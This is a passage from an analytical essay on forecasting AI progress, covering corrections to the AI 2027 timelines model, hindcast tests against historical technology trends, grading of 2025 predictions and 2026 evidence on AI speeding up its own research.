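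Correcting this bug alone delayed the median by nine months. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few small ones from the forecasters, moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500. They consider such revisions normal in a young field and point out that 30% is still substantial, but they partly accept titotal's criticism that the original model understated its uncertainty.

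titotal's broader objection is that people should not base life decisions on models without strong theory or successful tests. The forecasters reply that someone deciding whether to spend years at law school has to make some assumption about AI anyway, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. This supports using such a model as one piece of evidence. It doesn't support treating the share of runs that finish by 2027 as a measured probability.

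The forecasters added disclaimers that the original forecasts relied on intuitive judgement. Simulations in their December 2025 model start in 2012, so users can compare the early part of each path with what actually happened. They also removed a step based on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and admitted that the step had little purpose.

### Three checks

A reader can change the curve without changing any data. In the example with a 15-minute start, switching from the accelerating curve to an exponential one delays the target from 34 months to 58. *The practical value of flawed models* describes a similar test on the *AI 2027* code. The blogger thought the faster-than-exponential curve looked suspicious and set its probability to about zero.

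Another check is to widen the range of one input, especially one that the modeller has fixed. Every accelerating run in the original model used the same 10% reduction per doubling. A 5% reduction lengthens the 34 months to 44, and a 15% reduction shortens them to 26. Because it was fixed, this input would have had a Sobol index of zero in the published simulation, although it affects the date more than a sixty-billion-fold change in the starting horizon does.

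The third check is to **remove the feedback** by stopping AI from speeding up research any further. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the companion to the timelines model, estimates how long each step after a superhuman coder would take if only humans did the research on a fixed supply of chips. It then estimates how much AI would speed up that research.

| Next milestone | Median time for humans alone | 80% range | Speed-up at start and end of step |
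|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 1.5–10 years | 5× to 25× |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 2.3–380 years | 25× to 250× |
| Superintelligence in all fields | 95 years | 2.4–1,000,000 years | 250× to 2,000× |

(The first row leaves out a 15% chance that the superhuman coder already matches the best human researchers.)

The medians add up to 118 years of human research. If the speed-up rises by a constant percentage within each step, that research takes about ten months. The simulated median is 13 months, from March 2027 to April 2028, with an 80% range for the end date of June 2027 to after 2100. If the speed-up stays fivefold, the same work takes almost 24 years.

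The forecast of superintelligence within about a year therefore depends on the three later speed-ups, which are assumed for systems that nobody has built. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the figure of 25 mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical scenarios. The feedback matters much less in the midpoint run of Kwa's model, where freezing the feedback at its January 2026 level caused a delay of only about nine months.

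## Testing simulated trajectories against what happened

A hindcast uses only the data available at an earlier date, so it tests a model in the same way as a real forecast. A close fit to the whole record is weaker evidence, because the modeller had already seen the data when choosing the curve. Suppose a technology has gained 0, 1, 2.1 and 2.9 doublings in total by four successive years. A cubic curve passes exactly through all four points, while a straight line misses most of them slightly. Extended two years past the last point, the line gives 4.9 doublings, but the cubic gives a fall to 2.

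Hindsight can also influence the choice of model. Comparing the AI Futures Model's simulated paths with the record since 2012 only checks fit, because the forecasters chose the parameters in 2025. In 2012 nobody had measured a time horizon, and few people would have built a forecast around one.

A modeller can hindcast a simulation driven by research effort in two ways. Using the actual effort after the starting date tests only the law of motion, while predicting the effort as well tests the whole forecast.

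Such tests are rare for AI. The experts Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed in 2020 ranked checking forecasts among the field's highest priorities. Apart from the chess extrapolation, most earlier attempts to predict AI progress had not done well.

### A baseline from 53 technologies

A model that predicts progress moderately well may still do worse than a simple trend, so the test needs a baseline. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built one from the costs of products such as transistors, solar panels and beer. Their model is a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost changes every year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so one bad year raises costs in every later year, whereas a trend line with scatter assumes that costs return to the line.

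The forecast extends the latest cost at the average rate of the last m years. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the average squared error τ years ahead should be about

K² × (m−1)/(m−3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend. The table gives the square root of this formula, in multiples of K.

| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 16 yearly changes |
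|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14 | 7.2 |

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Adding one parameter for this correlation made the predicted errors match the actual ones at almost every horizon. They chose its value to match those same errors, so this part of the agreement comes from fitting.

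They then applied the method to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year to $0.82 per watt in 2013. The median forecast for 2030 was $0.15 per watt, with a 5% chance that the price would be no lower than in 2013.

The baseline also has a flaw. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because their full records showed no significant improvement. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which ones to drop. The published error ranges therefore apply only to technologies that will keep improving, and whether a technology will keep improving is part of what a forecaster wants to know.

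### Does research effort improve the forecast?

Farmer and Lafond think data on production, patents or research spending would probably improve their method, but they don't test this. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the closest large test, uses production data. It compares a simple time trend with Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law predicted only slightly better, and in the vast majority of cases the two methods' forecast errors were similar in size and in the same direction.

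We should expect this if production grows steadily. A fixed percentage change per doubling of production is then also a fixed percentage change per year, so the two methods give the same forecast. The same is true of research effort in Jones's law. Data on effort can improve a forecast only when the growth rate of effort changes. It did change for Stockfish, and including effort modestly improved the predictions.

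Nobody seems to have shown, across many technologies, that adding research effort to a model makes its forecasts more accurate than a random walk with drift. There is still a good reason to simulate research effort for AI, because forecasters expect the inputs to change. Chips and staff may grow more slowly after 2030, and AI may do more of the research. But this means relying on the model under the conditions where it has the least track record.

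### World output since 10,000 BC

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, fits a feedback model to a much longer record of estimated world economic output, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his equation, the growth rate tends to rise as the economy gets larger, as in Jones's law when the technology supplies its own research effort and r is above 1. He adds random shocks that accumulate, so the model produces a range of paths.

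The model fits the long record fairly well, even though annual growth rose from a tiny fraction of a percent to several percent. Its median projection reaches infinite output in 2047, so the equation must stop applying before then.

The model fits worst in the period with the best data. If the growth rate rises with the square root of output, it should have at least doubled since 1970, because world output has more than quadrupled. Growth slowed instead, and Roodman acknowledges that the model did not predict this. A common explanation is that people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer produced proportionally more people with ideas. If so, the feedback loop described by the equation had weakened before the forecast began. AI workers might restore the loop, but the historical record cannot show that they will.

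The early data are also weak, because estimates of ancient output rest largely on guesses about population. A curve through such figures is reasonable evidence that growth has sped up over millennia, but poor evidence for a date within a particular decade.

### Jumps and the random term

A random walk with normally distributed shocks almost never produces a sudden large advance. In 2020, the research group AI Impacts published a search for such advances in nearly 40 historical trends. It measured each one by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same gain. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a hundred years ahead. They include the first nuclear weapons, which released far more energy than earlier explosives of the same weight, and the SS Great Eastern, a ship much larger than any before it.

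Normally distributed shocks account poorly for sudden large jumps in progress. Farmer and Lafond find that faster-improving technologies are also noisier, and their fitted line implies that a technology improving by 10% a year has yearly shocks with a standard deviation, K, of about 0.1. For that technology, ten years' progress in a single year would be a shock of about nine standard deviations, which practically never happens under a normal distribution. A hundred years' progress in a year would be a shock of about a hundred standard deviations.

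Yet Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of such extreme errors in their data. The two results are compatible because they concern different measures. Average costs change gradually as factories adopt a new method, while a single project can suddenly raise a record for size or power. AI Impacts also looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so its sample probably has more of them than a random one would.

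A simulation of the price of running an AI system could therefore use shocks that are close to normally distributed. A simulation of the best score at each date should include occasional jumps, either drawn from a fat-tailed distribution or added as a separate event with a small yearly probability. Software can jump too, as Stockfish's efficiency did in 2020. The yearly probability would be mostly a guess, so the modeller should vary it between runs.

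### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made enough numerical predictions for its forecasters to grade it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
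| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

The forecasters gave each quantitative prediction a multiplier, with 1 meaning that progress was on pace and 0.5 meaning half as fast. For example, OpenAI's value took about six months after publication to reach a level that the scenario reached in about two, so its multiplier was about a third. They averaged the multipliers within each category and combined the categories, which gave 58–66% of the predicted pace, depending on the method. Averaging all 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. They rejected these figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and they were more uncertain about what AI could do with a given amount of it.

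In July 2026 they raised the grade to about 75%. A fuller update by Lifland and colleagues in August gave 70–90%, again depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. That update left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been surprisingly slow, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Part of the improvement may come from grading a different set of predictions.

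The same growth in time horizons can count as a success or a clear miss depending on which version of the forecast it is graded against, so a forecaster should save the exact forecast in advance. METR's horizon for 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path that the forecasters originally drew on their graph, which contained an error.

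The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research. Most of the shortfall comes from the forecast's starting estimate. After *AI 2027* appeared, METR ran a randomised trial in which software developers took longer when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project says it then lowered its estimate of the speed-up for early 2025, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. The low grade therefore doesn't show that the speed-up was growing slowly.

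The forecasters convert a grade into a date by lengthening the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, the rapid takeoff lasts throughout 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would last from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. When the forecasters also allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, the takeoff runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

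This method assumes that the ratio stays constant. But the predictions for 2025 mostly cover the part of the scenario in which AI contributes little to research. The takeoff depends on how strongly automated research feeds back into AI progress, which the 2025 data barely test. Whether the 2025 predictions were right or wrong, the takeoff could still be faster than predicted or not happen at all.

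### Where other forecasts went wrong

Other forecasters also expected too much from benchmarks in 2025. In a survey that year, respondents predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by December, but the best score was 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that the benchmark error gives forecasters as a group little reason to change their timelines. Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of AI's ability to do real work.

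In 2026 the errors went the other way. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of time horizons that the forecaster already considered clearly too conservative by early March. In April, the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Over a year, that raises predicted growth from about 4.5-fold to about sevenfold.

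Older simulations can be tested over a longer period, and checking their inputs separately is more informative than checking the predicted date. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Cotra's and Davidson's models. Their estimates of companies' willingness to spend and the price of computation were close, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, a 30% rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and a 200% rate gives a 243-fold gain. The 30% came mainly from a study of an easy image-recognition task, on which researchers had already made most of the available improvements. So the equation may have been adequate, and the forecast wrong because of one badly measured input.

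### The pace of progress in 2026

Models with feedback differ on whether the acceleration should already have been visible in 2026. In the midpoint run of Kwa's model, software efficiency and computing power both grow at close to their starting rates during 2026, so overall progress should look steady. In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of that year.

Epoch AI's capability index seemed to support the steady path at first. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put its growth at 15 points a year, close to the average since 2024. In their model, steady growth of the index corresponds to steady exponential growth of effective compute.

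Time horizons are less useful because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A central path from the *AI 2027* timelines model reaches a horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at 80% success by the end of 2026. METR would need much longer tasks to check this.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. In its report of 5 November, METR estimated that the company's pace had roughly doubled, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and measured its progress by scores on well-specified tests. Mowshowitz gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and adds that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only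 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The two findings differ less than they seem to, because AI's part of METR's estimated speed-up is about 1.7-fold, which is less than a doubling. But METR's Ajeya Cotra interprets the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If software provides half of AI progress and computing power the rest, software research would have to be about 2.4 times as fast, compared with 1.9 times in the scenario. Three months earlier, the speed-up in AI progress had been among the measures furthest behind the scenario. It may have risen that much, but such a large revision also shows that nobody can measure it well.

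The evidence has other weaknesses:

- The result depends on which models count. Mowshowitz reports that public models alone are consistent with a single step up at Claude Mythos and no change in pace otherwise. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes the acceleration much clearer. Over a single year, one step can look like a faster trend. If the index normally rises by 15 points and the last model is 10 points above the trend, the measured pace is 25 points, or 1.7 times normal.
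- Anthropic withheld the most important data, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing them could help competitors speed up their own research. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but called the size of the speed-up hard to determine. Mother Jones also quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and mentions critics who doubt METR's independence because it needs the company's cooperation.
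- Tests with clear answers may overstate progress on research. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implies.

METR's finding is still the best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Naam's data don't refute it, because they concern a different company and a different quantity, but they make it risky to assume that a doubled pace on tests means a doubled pace of research.

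### Why r = 0.8 and r = 1.2 still look alike

Even an exact measurement of the 2026 speed-up would not show whether r is above 1. Suppose β is 0.5. Doubling the pace of software progress then takes 5.7 times the research effort if λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8), but only 3.2 times if λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2). Nobody knows how much automation has really increased research effort well enough to tell these cases apart. Progress can also keep accelerating for a while with r below 1, as long as AI keeps taking over more of the research.

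Data from before 2025 have a different problem. Research effort then came almost entirely from people and growing computing power, and when effort doesn't depend on the progress being simulated, growth doesn't change abruptly as r passes 1. If effort grows 2.4-fold a year, as staff at the leading laboratories did, efficiency should eventually grow 2.0-fold a year with r = 0.8 and 2.9-fold with r = 1.2. Published estimates of the actual gain range from 1.1-fold to ninefold a year, which includes both predictions.

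The difference would become clearer if AI did all the research, but only over time. The table assumes this full automation, a fixed stock of chips, and efficiency that initially grows 2.5-fold a year. The last column shows how far random shocks alone would typically move the result up or down if AI software is as noisy as Farmer and Lafond's fitted line implies for a technology improving that fast (a K of about 0.7).

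| Years | Efficiency with r = 0.8 | Efficiency with r = 1.2 | Ratio between them | Typical effect of shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 2.1× |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 2.8× |
| 3 | 11 | 25 | 2.2 | 3.5× |
| 5 | 43 | 458 | 11 | 5× |

After three years, the gap between the two paths is still smaller than the typical effect of luck. Comparing each year's gain separately makes better use of the data, but even five years of gains would separate the two values by only about 1.7 standard deviations. AI software may be less noisy. With a K of 0.3, closer to the figure for transistors, three years would separate the values about as well as five years would at the higher noise level. These calculations also assume that the modeller knows the starting pace and measures efficiency without error, and neither is true today.

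Waiting for the curves to diverge would also defeat the purpose of the forecast, since the explosion would be well under way by then. Better data on the inputs could help sooner. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring AI companies to report the share of research that AI does, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. With those figures, a modeller could run a hindcast every few months, using the actual inputs to predict the gain in efficiency and comparing it with the reported gain.
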